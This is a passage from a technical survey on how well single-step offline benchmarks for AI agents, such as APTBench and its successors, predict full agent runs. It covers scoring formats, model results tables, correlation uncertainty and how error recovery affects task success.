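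| Option | Tokens | ln P(a given q) | Per token | ln P(a given u) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the task | 3 | −6 | −2.0 | −7 | 1 |
| Search for "Badra Gunba university education" | 10 | −15 | −1.5 | −40 | 25 |

Without a correction, the model appears to choose to stop, but with either correction it appears to choose the search. In next-step items, however, the second correction favors any option that repeats the name "Badra Gunba", including a wrong one, because the name is very improbable after a bare cue and quite probable after a history that mentions it.

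Small models often do better with likelihood scoring. To answer with a letter, a model has to compare the options, keep track of which label belongs to the best one and write that label. Ordinary text gives it little practice at this. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU throughout its training. Its letter answers were no better than chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although likelihood scoring had already detected some knowledge of the material. After that, letter answers became the better measure. On the school science test ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of 15 finished base models were near chance with letters and above chance with likelihoods.

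A model that can't use the answer letters may mostly pick the same one. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024), the early model GPT-2 was right almost every time the answer was A and almost never otherwise. By contrast, *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) reports that a model with 1.6 billion parameters improved steadily during training when scored by likelihood. A developer who scores a model early in training by the letters it picks may therefore see a sudden jump that comes from learning the format rather than the subject.

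Likelihood scoring, by contrast, underestimates strong models. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when it answered with a letter and 69.0% when the likelihood of each answer's text was scored. Likelihood scoring also can't handle options such as "none of the above", because the model doesn't see the other options. Gu and colleagues therefore run both formats and keep the higher score for each model.

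The better format also depends on the question. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 22 models and eight exams, without solved examples. Letters scored higher on the five exams that ask direct questions, including MMLU (63.6% to 40.1%). Likelihoods scored higher on the three that ask for a continuation, including HellaSwag (70.8% to 34.4%). Giving the models up to ten solved examples narrowed these gaps, but the weaker format often still scored lower. Letters may have scored higher partly because of how the likelihoods were corrected. Lee and colleagues divided by the number of tokens, whereas Gu and colleagues found that subtracting the bare-cue score worked best for all 15 of their models on OpenBookQA, one of the exams where letters scored higher.

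Next-step items have features of both groups. The next plan in a bug fix continues a record, much like the next sentence of a story, while choosing the best of seven report outlines requires comparing them. Likelihood scoring would also work poorly for choosing among APTBench's reports, because some of the damaged versions contain typos and scrambled paragraphs, which make a text less probable whether or not the model can judge a report.

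Qin and colleagues score the multiple-choice items by the letter alone, so a small model could score low because it has trouble with the format, the content or both. For most item types, a builder could check by also scoring the likelihood of each option. This would take only modest extra compute, because the software can process a long history once and reuse it for every option.

### What 14 base models scored

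Qin and colleagues tested 14 base models with 1.7 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both their total and active parameter counts. The last two columns show each model's APTBench averages for software engineering and web research.

| Base model | Parameters (used per token) | Software | Research |
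|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 24.27 | 28.52 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 3B | 22.73 | 25.07 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3B | 24.34 | 27.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 38.75 | 40.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 41.62 | 42.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 27B | 34.69 | 41.25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B (3B) | 41.60 | 45.55 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36B | 49.93 | 61.56 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B (12B) | 41.85 | 51.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B (17B) | 34.86 | 43.20 |
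| GLM-4.5 | 355B (32B) | 40.27 | 58.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (37B) | 49.15 | 61.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B (37B) | 50.01 | 66.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 1T (32B) | 52.56 | 53.12 |

Within the Qwen3 family, scores jump between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and change little in larger models. Qin and colleagues conclude that agent abilities emerge only above a certain size, and that smaller models are unsuitable for building agents.

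The separate results make this less clear. About 70% of the software gain comes from two of the eight tasks, choosing a setup plan and choosing a fix for a setup error. Both are multiple-choice tasks whose wrong options are damaged copies of the right one. The average for the other six tasks rises only from 23.6 to 29.4. When the two models wrote short answers to the English research questions, their exact-match scores were almost the same (30.7% and 30.2%).

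The smaller model may therefore have had trouble with the answer letters. On the setup errors, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B both scored 17.01%, or 25 of 147 questions. They would get identical scores if they both always chose the same letter, but the match could also be a coincidence. Counting the letters each model chose would show which explanation is right. Trouble with letters can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-1.7B scored well above chance on the next steps in English web research.

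The evidence for the plateau also comes from few models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, and the larger Qwen3 base models were not public, so the clearest evidence is the comparison between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Even between those two, the share of correct next plans in bug fixes rose from 42% to 53%, but tasks on which every model scored near chance held the average down.

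Later results are evidence against a fixed size threshold. *Youtu-LLM* reports that a model with just under 2 billion parameters scored close to Qwen3-4B in both areas of APTBench. Llama3.1-8B, with four times as many parameters, scored about the same as Qwen3-1.7B.

Seed-OSS-36B almost matched DeepSeek-V3.1 on software and beat Kimi K2 on research, though it has only a small fraction of their total parameters. All three use between 32 and 37 billion parameters per token, and Qin and colleagues suggest that around 30 billion could be a "sweet spot" for agents. That size alone is not enough, because Gemma3-27B scored below Qwen3-8B in both areas.

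Kimi K2's research average is also a poor measure of how well it chose next steps. It was the best of the 14 models at this in both English (86.6%) and Chinese (79.4%), but it did worse on items with very long prompts. For example, it picked the best English report 41% of the time, compared with 90% for Seed-OSS-36B.

Models of similar size can score very differently. Qwen3-4B's averages are 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B's on software and 49% higher on research, and GLM-4.5-Air's are higher than Llama 4 Scout's by about 20% on software and 19% on research. Qin and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to whether the developers had prepared their training data with agents in mind. This is plausible, but the models come from different companies and may differ in many other ways, such as how long they were trained and how much code was in their training data. A controlled test would start from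 one model and change only the data.

### How one failed task moves an average

GLM-4.5's zero on bug-fix commands lowers its average software score from 46.03 to 40.27. The drop is this large because the task counts for an eighth of the score, though it supplies only 6% of the software questions.

Dropping a hard task raises every model's average, so a fair comparison has to drop it for all of them.

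| Base model | All eight tasks | Without bug-fix commands |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 52.56 | 55.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.01 | 53.07 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 49.93 | 53.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.15 | 52.08 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.85 | 43.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.62 | 43.59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.60 | 43.34 |
| GLM-4.5 | 40.27 | 46.03 |

GLM-4.5 moves from eighth place to fifth, ahead of the smaller GLM-4.5-Air. It would also be fifth, with an average of 43.6, if it had matched GLM-4.5-Air's 27% on the missing task. A developer who looked only at the published average would conclude that tripling the model's size had made it slightly worse at software engineering.

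The citation questions may have a similar problem. Each lists six statements, up to three of them correct, so the model may have to write several letters after "The supported statements are (". Qwen3-1.7B got one of the 189 Chinese questions right. If an answer must contain every correct letter and no others, there are 41 possible answers, and choosing among them at random would get about five of the 189 questions right. A model that always stopped after one letter could get fewer than five right.

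Builders can catch such failures by reporting how many answers the marking program could read and by reading the outputs whenever a capable model scores near zero.

### Mathematics and tool use in Youtu-LLM

The mathematics and tool-use questions that *Youtu-LLM* added to APTBench in December 2025 outnumber the original ones, at 6,744.

| Area | What the model has to do | Format | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
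| Mathematics, planning | Name the most important ability a problem requires | Five options | 1,448 |
| Mathematics, action | Carry out one calculation | Multiple choice, with altered numbers or operators as wrong options | 1,101 |
| Mathematics, feedback | Judge whether a full solution is correct | True or false | 1,198 |
| Tools, selection | Choose the right tool | Multiple choice | 894 |
| Tools, parameters | Write the parameters and their values for a given tool | Text completion | 2,103 |

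The tool questions, taken from the tool-use tests ACEBench and BFCL, resemble next-step items because the model gets a context and has to choose or complete a call. The mathematics questions are less like recorded decisions. In the planning question, for instance, the model has to give a category such as "theorem application" rather than the next line of a solution.

| Base model | Software | Research | Mathematics | Tools |
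|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.1 | 28.5 | 59.9 | 56.7 |
| Youtu-LLM 2B | 37.9 | 38.6 | 68.0 | 64.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 24.3 | 27.2 | 60.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 32.8 | 36.4 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 40.5 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 23.6 | 30.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

The mathematics scores are higher partly because guessing is right half the time on the true-or-false questions. The software column isn't fully comparable with the earlier results either. Qwen3-4B scores 41.9 here and 38.75 in the original paper, although the number of questions is the same.

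Youtu-LLM 2B may have had an advantage in mathematics. Its developers made training data with an agent that, for each problem, first chose the abilities it required from a list of eleven. The planning questions appear to use the same kind of list. The model could have learned the categories without getting better at planning a solution.

The developers also used APTBench to track the last stage of pre-training, which covered 340 billion tokens, about 60% of them from records of agents at work. The average APTBench score rose by more than 6 points, or 13.7%, and a large part of that gain came in the first 34 billion tokens. They then post-trained two versions of the model, one that had gone through this stage and one that hadn't. The first solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12.4% for the second, and did better on four of five other agent tests.

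This is closer to a controlled test of training data than comparing SmolLM3 with Qwen3. But if the other version skipped the stage, it also trained on less text, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. *Youtu-LLM* points out that the average gain on the six agent tests, 14.4%, is close to the gain on APTBench. However, the individual changes ranged from −2.2% to +42.7%, and the average without SWE-bench Verified is 8.7%, so the match is probably luck.

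### Probes for training checkpoints

Peng, Zhang and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison in *TRAJLONG* (October 2026). They started several training runs from the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Each run used the same 30 billion tokens of general text, plus 10 billion tokens made from records of agents at work. One run used the records unchanged. Others used questions and answers made from the records, which trained the model to find a passage (retrieval), combine several documents or track how a file changed. A final run mixed all three kinds of question.

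To see what each version had learned before post-training, Peng and colleagues built seven short tests on the model of APTBench.

| Test | What the model has to choose or write | Questions | How the answer is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug localization | The number of the faulty line | 114 | Written number |
| Bug fixing | The right replacement for that line, from four | 114 | Most probable letter |
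| Code summary | The description that fits a piece of code, from four | 235 | Written letter |
| Planning preference | The next action in a web search, from six | 181 | Written letter |
| Multi-hop replanning | How to continue after a tool fails, from four | 210 | Most probable letter |
| Tool selection | The right tool, from three or four | 103 | Written letter |
| Argument filling | The missing value in a tool call, from four | 325 | Most probable letter |

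Asking for a line number avoids a weakness of APTBench's bug-location items, whose wrong options can overlap the faulty code. The replanning test also covers an agent whose original plan has stopped working, a situation that tends to be missing from runs filtered for success.

Different training data improved different abilities. At the end of training, the version trained to combine documents was the only one of the three specialized versions to score higher on replanning than the version trained on unprocessed records, and it gained 4.25 points on code summaries. The version trained to track file changes was best at locating bugs but fell behind on both planning tests. Retrieval training lowered scores on code summaries and replanning. A developer choosing a data mix would not have seen these trade-offs in a single average.

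Many of the differences are small, though. The 4.25-point difference is about ten more correct answers out of 235. The 2.86-point gain in locating bugs is harder to interpret because the score gives equal weight to two groups of different sizes, 82 questions about Python and 32 about other languages. Three more correct answers in the smaller group and three fewer in the larger one would produce this gain without changing the total number of bugs found.

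Peng and colleagues also compared these results with tests of long-context reading. Model versions that improved more at tracing connections in a large graph tended to improve more at fixing bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the comparison covers only five versions, and if the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear 13% of the time. They also looked at many pairs of tests, which makes it more likely that some would correlate strongly by chance.

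## How well step scores predict full agent runs

Developers mostly want a next-step score because it may predict something that takes more resources to measure, such as how well the same model would do in live runs or how well a base model will do after post-training. The second is harder to predict because it also depends on how the developer later trains the model.

Researchers check such predictions by scoring a group of models both ways and calculating a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ, the rank correlation used earlier, ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order. With n models and no ties,

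ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For ten models, three separate swaps between neighbors in an otherwise identical order give a ρ of 0.964.

### APTBench and later coding performance

Qin and colleagues compared base models' APTBench scores with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. APTBench's software and web-research averages both had a strong positive correlation with later coding performance. Three ordinary tests, MMLU, the math test GSM8K and the short programming exercises in EvalPlus, had only a weak one. Most of the correlations between five ordinary tests and four agent benchmarks were negative. For example, GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K but did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as two models that scored above 92 on GSM8K.

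The contrast with ordinary tests is not entirely fair, because the two comparisons used different sets of models. Qin and colleagues list 12 models for the ordinary tests, but only six of them are among the 14 base models they tested on APTBench. Some of the others had no public base version. The ordinary test scores also fell mostly between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

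Removing the questions with very long prompts strengthened APTBench's correlations with agent performance. Qin and colleagues suggest that some models handle long inputs poorly, which hides their other abilities. But in software engineering, the removed questions asked for the next plan or next command in a bug fix, and these were the only two software tasks made by cutting agent runs. The software score that best predicted agent performance therefore contained no decisions from agent runs. In web research, the removed questions were about reports and citations, and the next-step questions remained.

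### A second test with ten newer models

A year later, Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on ten base models and compared the scores with the SWE-bench Verified results of the models' post-trained versions. The table shows the two averages and some of the individual tasks.

| APTBench result | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Software average | 0.942 | 0.879 |
| Research average | 0.962 | 0.903 |
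| Next step in web research (English) | 0.923 | 0.842 |
| Next step in web research (Chinese) | 0.903 | 0.855 |
| Next plan in a bug fix | 0.873 | 0.806 |
| Next command in a bug fix | 0.394 | 0.232 |
| Overall plan for setting up software | 0.910 | 0.818 |
| Solution to a setup error | 0.871 | 0.770 |
| Correct fix for a bug | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Location of a bug | 0.457 | 0.377 |
| Correct test for a bug | 0.434 | 0.316 |
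| Final answer in web research (Chinese, ROUGE-1) | 0.964 | 0.988 |

Three of the four next-step results predicted coding performance well. The exception was the score for producing the next command in a bug fix. APTBench marks this task by exact match, and GLM-4.5 scored zero on it in the original study. Scores for locating bugs and choosing tests also predicted little, as expected, since the original models scored close to chance on those tasks.

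Word overlap between the models' Chinese answers to web-research questions and the reference answers best predicted how the models ranked as coding agents. Repairing Python code doesn't require writing short answers in Chinese, so the two probably correlate because models with more or better training tend to do well at both. A test can therefore rank models correctly without measuring the abilities that make them good agents. This becomes a problem when a developer uses the score to choose training data, because data that helps with Chinese answers could raise the score without producing a better coding agent.

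Rank correlations varied widely among short coding tests. CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of a small program, had a correlation of 0.758, while MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, had almost none (0.091).

### Faulty questions that still predict

Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of APTBench's multiple-choice software questions and found that 43% were invalid, meaning that the official answer was wrong or another option was also correct.

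| Question | Audited | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fix for a bug | 232 | 27% |
| Next plan in a bug fix | 243 | 33% |
| Correct test for a bug | 1,060 | 42% |
| Solution to a setup error | 147 | 90% |

In one question about a bug fix, two options had the same text, "I need to run the script again," but only one was marked correct. In another, about a setup problem, a user had asked how a dataset was processed, but the official answer was to reinstall a software package. The audit relied on automated review, with code execution where needed, so some of its verdicts may also be wrong.

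The setup-error questions had by far the most faults, yet their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.871 with later coding performance. This may be because the wrong options are damaged copies of the official answer, so a capable model could recognize the undamaged plan even if that plan doesn't solve the user's problem. Such questions can separate strong models from weak ones, but their scores don't measure how often a model would choose a good solution.

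### Scoring the probability of a recorded action

A developer can skip the questions and calculate how probable a base model finds the actions in a successful run. The usual unit is bits per byte. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 costs three. For an action made of tokens t₁ to t_m that takes up B bytes of text,

bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ P(tⱼ | history, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁).

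A lower value means the model assigns the recorded action a higher probability. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the values comparable between models with different tokenizers.

Yu and colleagues measured 0.092 bits per byte for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base and 0.149 for Nemotron-3-Nano-Base on actions from one set of coding runs. At these rates, the Qwen model would give a 100-byte action a probability of about 1 in 590, and the Nemotron model about 1 in 31,000.

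The runs came from DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks separate from SWE-bench Verified. Across the ten base models, bits per byte on the step that first passes the project's tests had a rank correlation of 0.964 with later SWE-bench Verified scores, compared with 0.915 when averaged over every step. Pearson's r was nearly the same for both, at 0.965 for the chosen step and 0.960 for all steps, so the chosen step's advantage comes from a few changes in the models' order. Scoring every step needs only the text of the run, so a developer could get most of the predictive value with much less work.

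Bits per byte shares a weakness with exact match, because the model may assign a low probability to an equally good action that is worded differently. Bits per byte can also miss small errors. Yu and colleagues point out that changing one character can break a working edit while hardly affecting its probability. They therefore also made four-option questions from the chosen steps, using edits that failed the project's tests as wrong options. The base models scored between 29% and 51% on the questions from DeepSWE, and the rank correlation between their scores and later performance was 0.867.

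That result depended on showing the models all four options together, and they could reason briefly before answering. When the option with the fewest bits per byte was taken as the model's answer instead, the rank correlation fell to 0.665 and the average accuracy fell from 41% to 27%, close to chance. A measure can rank models well when averaged over many actions and still separate good actions from bad ones poorly.

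Other developers use similar measures. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Cursor chose the base model for its coding model Composer 2 partly by how well the candidates predicted code from unseen projects. It also tested whether they could keep track of changing information and answer deliberately difficult questions. Qin and colleagues write that DeepSeek explored the likelihood of agent trajectories as a predictor. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on models for command-line agents, describes tracking bits per byte on held-out agent runs during training, alongside tests of separate abilities. None of these accounts gives a correlation with later agent performance.

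### The same model offline and live

If a model has already been post-trained, researchers can compare its offline score directly with its own live runs. Gupta and colleagues compared 12 models' scores on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions with their live results on SpatialWorld, which places agents in eight simulators. The AgentVQA questions cover navigation and the arrangement of objects. The rank correlation between the models' scores on these questions and on SpatialWorld's physical tasks was 0.895.

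That figure applies to the most closely matched pair of tests. Scores in AgentVQA's other domains, which include websites, games and robotics, generally agreed less well with SpatialWorld scores. The overall AgentVQA score may therefore predict performance on a particular job less well than the score for the most similar domain.

Gupta and colleagues also compared AgentVQA with three general tests and found rank correlations of 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro. This shows that AgentVQA measures something different from those tests. Showing that it also predicts live performance better than they do would require comparing the general tests with SpatialWorld too.

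Wang and colleagues found a link between scores on AgentNetBench and on live desktop tests, but it may differ for models trained on other data. Their own models were trained on demonstrations from the same collection as the benchmark, which could raise the offline score more than the live one.

Even if offline and live scores were very highly correlated, an offline score could not be read as a live success rate. If every model's live score were exactly half its offline score, the correlation would be 1. In the phone tests by Im and colleagues, the agent's offline success rate on crowded screens was far above its live one. Measuring whether an agent is reliable enough to use therefore requires full runs.

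### Prediction without recorded runs

*PACE* predicts agent performance from ordinary test questions that have nothing to do with recorded runs. Its pool contains almost 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and tests of planning and tool use. The method needs a group of models whose scores on both the pool and a full agent benchmark are already known. It first looks for questions on which the better agents tend to score higher, giving some preference to questions that also reflect broad differences between models. It then fits a weighted sum,

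predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C·x_C,

where each x is the model's score on one of the C selected questions and each w is a weight learned from the known models.

With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the models' benchmark ranking by chance. *PACE* therefore leaves out one model at a time, chooses questions and weights using the other models, and predicts the left-out model's score. Across 14 models and four agent benchmarks, the average error was under 4 percentage points, the rank correlation was above 0.80, and the method ordered about 85% of model pairs correctly. About 100 questions were enough for strong predictions, at less than 1% of the cost of a full evaluation.

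These results weaken the argument that a test must resemble an agent's work to predict how well the agent will perform. They also suggest that an ordinary test can contain some useful questions even if its overall score correlates poorly with agent performance. But the question weights come from existing models, and the relationship could change for a model with a very different mix of training data. The 14 models were also already able to work as agents, so the results do not show that the method would predict how well a base model will perform after post-training.

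### Comparing checkpoints of one model

A developer choosing training data usually compares versions of the same model, which may be much closer to one another than models from different companies. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* tested several predictors on such versions. NVIDIA's researchers studied midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which a model is trained on long software projects, records of code changes and some agent runs. They gave each midtrained version the same post-training, then measured its performance in full runs.

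They tracked four measures before post-training:

- bits per byte on the decisive steps of DeepSWE runs, following the method of Yu and colleagues
- bits per byte on whole software projects
- RepoBench, a test of completing code with other files in view
- LoCoDiff, which gives the model the history of changes to a file and asks for the file's final contents.

APTBench was not among them, so this study does not show how well its questions would have worked.

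The table gives two of the measures for three versions of the model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, alongside the results of full runs after post-training. SWE-bench Multilingual contains bugs from projects in nine programming languages, and Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks.

| Midtraining tokens | Bits per byte, decisive steps | LoCoDiff, files exactly right | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
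|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 0.0% | 60.7% | 55.8% | 22.6% |
| 100 billion | 0.144 | 21.5% | 64.1% | 57.4% | 22.5% |
| 500 billion | 0.140 | 26.8% | 64.5% | 62.8% | 23.6% |

All four measures improved with training, and the final version also scored highest on all three agent benchmarks shown. But the sizes of the changes do not match. Bits per byte and the SWE-bench Verified score improved mostly in the first 100 billion tokens, while SWE-bench Multilingual gained 1.6 points in that period and another 5.4 afterwards. A developer who stopped training when bits per byte leveled off would have missed most of the Multilingual gain.

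Training data can directly raise the score on a measure, as it did with LoCoDiff. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained two versions of the model on 10 billion tokens each, and half of one version's data was made from code changes. That version got 29.8% of the files exactly right, compared with 1.3% for the other. It also beat the version trained on 500 billion tokens of the full mix. A developer who chose by LoCoDiff alone would favor the code-change data, but the comparison did not test whether that data produced a better agent.

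Bits per byte on decisive steps correlated best with results after post-training, but the researchers concluded that none of the four measures tracked those results closely enough to guide their choice of training data. They give no correlation coefficients to support this conclusion, so readers cannot tell how far the measures fell short.

They instead gave each candidate a short post-training run of 33 billion tokens, then tested it on full agent runs. This measures the outcome more directly but can also rank close candidates in the wrong order. A version midtrained without agent runs scored 1.0 point below the original on SWE-bench Verified after the short post-training run and 0.8 points above it after a longer one. Repeating the same evaluation can produce differences of about this size.

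### Why both findings can be true

Differences between models are easier to detect when they are large. The ten models that Yu and colleagues studied ranged from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified after post-training, while the three versions of the NVIDIA model ranged from 60.7% to 64.5%.

The ten scores also fall into five groups with clear gaps between them. Three models scored 78% to 81%, three scored 69% to 71%, two scored 58% to 61%, and the last two groups are single models at 52% and 39%. A test that put the groups in the right order but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.945. If it reversed the order within every group, the correlation would still be 0.891. A rank correlation of 0.9 in this set therefore doesn't show that a test can tell close models apart.

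Based on Pearson's r, a straight line fitted to the ten models' APTBench software scores would predict their SWE-bench Verified scores with a typical error of about 4.8 points. Using bits per byte on the chosen step instead would reduce the error to about 3.7 points, which is still nearly as large as the entire 3.8-point gain from midtraining.

Some of this error comes from differences in how companies post-train their models, and would disappear in a comparison of versions that all receive the same post-training. To see how much this helps, let s be the spread (standard deviation) in agent performance that the offline score predicts, and e the spread it misses. The correlation is then

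r = s / √(s² + e²).

If s is 13 points and e is 3.7, roughly the values for the ten models, r is 0.96. If s is only 2 points, as it might be for checkpoints of one model, r falls to 0.48. Halving e would raise r to 0.73, still too low to rely on for close decisions.

In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, three base models received identical post-training and then resolved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Bits per byte and the four-option questions both ranked the models correctly when the recorded runs came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but both swapped one pair when the runs came from DeepSWE. A random ordering of three models would be correct one time in six. These models were also much further apart than most checkpoints that a developer has to choose between.

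Agent benchmarks also rank models somewhat differently from one another. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores is about 0.83. Bits per byte on the chosen DeepSWE steps predicted the Terminal-Bench order as well as SWE-bench Verified did (0.833). Kimi K2 ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, so no single offline ranking could match both. A developer therefore needs to decide which kind of agent work matters before choosing a test to predict it.

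### How uncertain the correlations are

All of these correlations come from small groups of models. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty in Pearson's r is to convert it to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back. For a correlation of 0.9 from eight models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. The next table applies this method to the results above. The AgentVQA figure is a rank correlation, for which the method is only approximate and the interval slightly wider.

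| Offline measure | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTBench software average | 10 | 0.942 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| APTBench research average | 10 | 0.962 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Bits per byte, chosen DeepSWE step | 10 | 0.965 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| RepoBench | 10 | 0.690 | 0.11 to 0.92 |
| AgentVQA spatial planning | 12 | 0.895 | 0.65 to 0.97 |

The data is good evidence that the first three measures have some ability to predict full agent runs, but it isn't enough to tell which of them is best. The interval for RepoBench is so wide that it overlaps the others. The first four rows use the same ten models, so a proper comparison would resample the models and recalculate the difference between two correlations each time.

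These intervals also assume that the models are independent. The ten models come from only seven families, since three are Nemotron models and two are DeepSeek models. Models in one family often share training data and methods. If the ten models provided only as much information as seven independent ones, the interval for APTBench's software average would widen to 0.65 to 0.99. Families that come in several sizes can also inflate a correlation, because almost any test that favors larger models will put them in the right order. Researchers could check for this by leaving out one family at a time and reporting how well model size alone predicts the results.

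Choosing tasks or settings after seeing the results can make a correlation look stronger than it is. APTBench has 19 results. If each had a true correlation of 0.8 with agent performance and their errors were independent, the highest measured correlation would be about 0.95 in a sample of ten models. The real results are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it is a reason to doubt that Chinese web-research answers are the best predictor of coding skill. The stronger correlation after removing APTBench's long questions needs the same caution, because it was measured on the same models used to find the problem.

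The correlation also depends on the source of the recorded runs. For the same ten models, the rank correlation for the four-option questions was 0.903 when the runs came from SWE-bench Verified, 0.867 when they came from DeepSWE and 0.61 when they came from SWE-bench Pro.

It is fairer to fix the questions and scoring rules before testing them on new models. Yu and colleagues' reproduction comes close to this for APTBench's two averages. Eight of their ten base models were not in the original study, and both correlations were still above 0.9. However, the questions had been public for a year, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

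## What single-decision tests miss: accumulated errors and recovery

A step score averages the results of separate decisions, but the outcome of a run depends on how its decisions combine. Two models with the same step accuracy can have very different task success rates if only one of them corrects its mistakes.

### From step accuracy to task success

The simplest link between the two scores treats every error as fatal. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, then for a task of n steps

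task success = pⁿ.

At 20 steps, a step accuracy of 95% gives a task success rate of 36%, and 99% gives 82%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 13 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, but adds only four or five correct answers on a 500-item test.

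The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 91% on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes 48% of 20-step tasks, not the 36% the formula predicts, because its errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The best model in the original Mind2Web study got 52.0% of steps right, and tasks averaged 7.3 steps. The formula predicts a task success rate of about 0.8%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. Since one wrong step fails the task, differences in task length and difficulty probably explain the gap.

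### What recovery changes

In a live run, an agent can often undo a mistake. A simple model of this has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent that is on track leaves with probability a, and one that is off track returns with probability r. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track after n steps is

r/(a + r) + a/(a + r) · (1 − a − r)ⁿ.

The second term soon becomes negligible unless both probabilities are small. With a = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the agent is on track about 91% of the time.

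| Chance of leaving the track per step | Chance of returning per step | On track after 20 steps | On track after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 68% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 0% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 91% |

The first three rows all fit a step accuracy of 95%. Items cut from successful runs mostly measure a, because their histories are on track, and provide little information about r. They can rank models in the wrong order, because a model that makes an error on 5% of steps but recovers quickly does better than one that makes an error on 1% and never recovers.

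Some errors are permanent, such as deleting a file that has no backup. If one error in ten is permanent and the agent recovers from the others at the 50% rate, the 91% in the third row falls to 84% after 20 steps and 58% after 100.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents recover from errors without outside help in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest took 78 steps.

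These figures lie between the extremes in the table. Suppose a model makes an error on 5% of steps, recovers from 55% of its errors within a step or two, and never recovers from the rest. It would be on track after 20 steps about 61% of the time.

Recovery rates also differ between models. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) reports a wider gap on the tool-use test BFCL, where Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from more than 50% of errors and the much smaller Qwen3-8B from about 20%.

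Agents can recover from every error and still fail the task. Among the runs with errors that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Some unrepaired errors must therefore have been harmless. Runs with complete recovery probably also had fewer errors and easier tasks, so the difference of roughly 40 points likely overstates the benefit of recovery itself.

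### Histories the model did not write

The off-policy history in a next-step item can put the model in a situation it would never have reached itself. In a full run, the model continues from its own searches, edits and mistakes. Qu and colleagues state that offline evaluation assumes the model stays on the recorded path.

In the second item from the Abkhazia run, for example, the history supplies the name Badra Gunba, so a model that would have failed to find the name still chooses the next search as if it had succeeded. Because each item starts from the recorded history rather than the model's own earlier answers, 20 items from one run can catch 20 separate first mistakes, but they don't test whether the model would make another mistake after the first.

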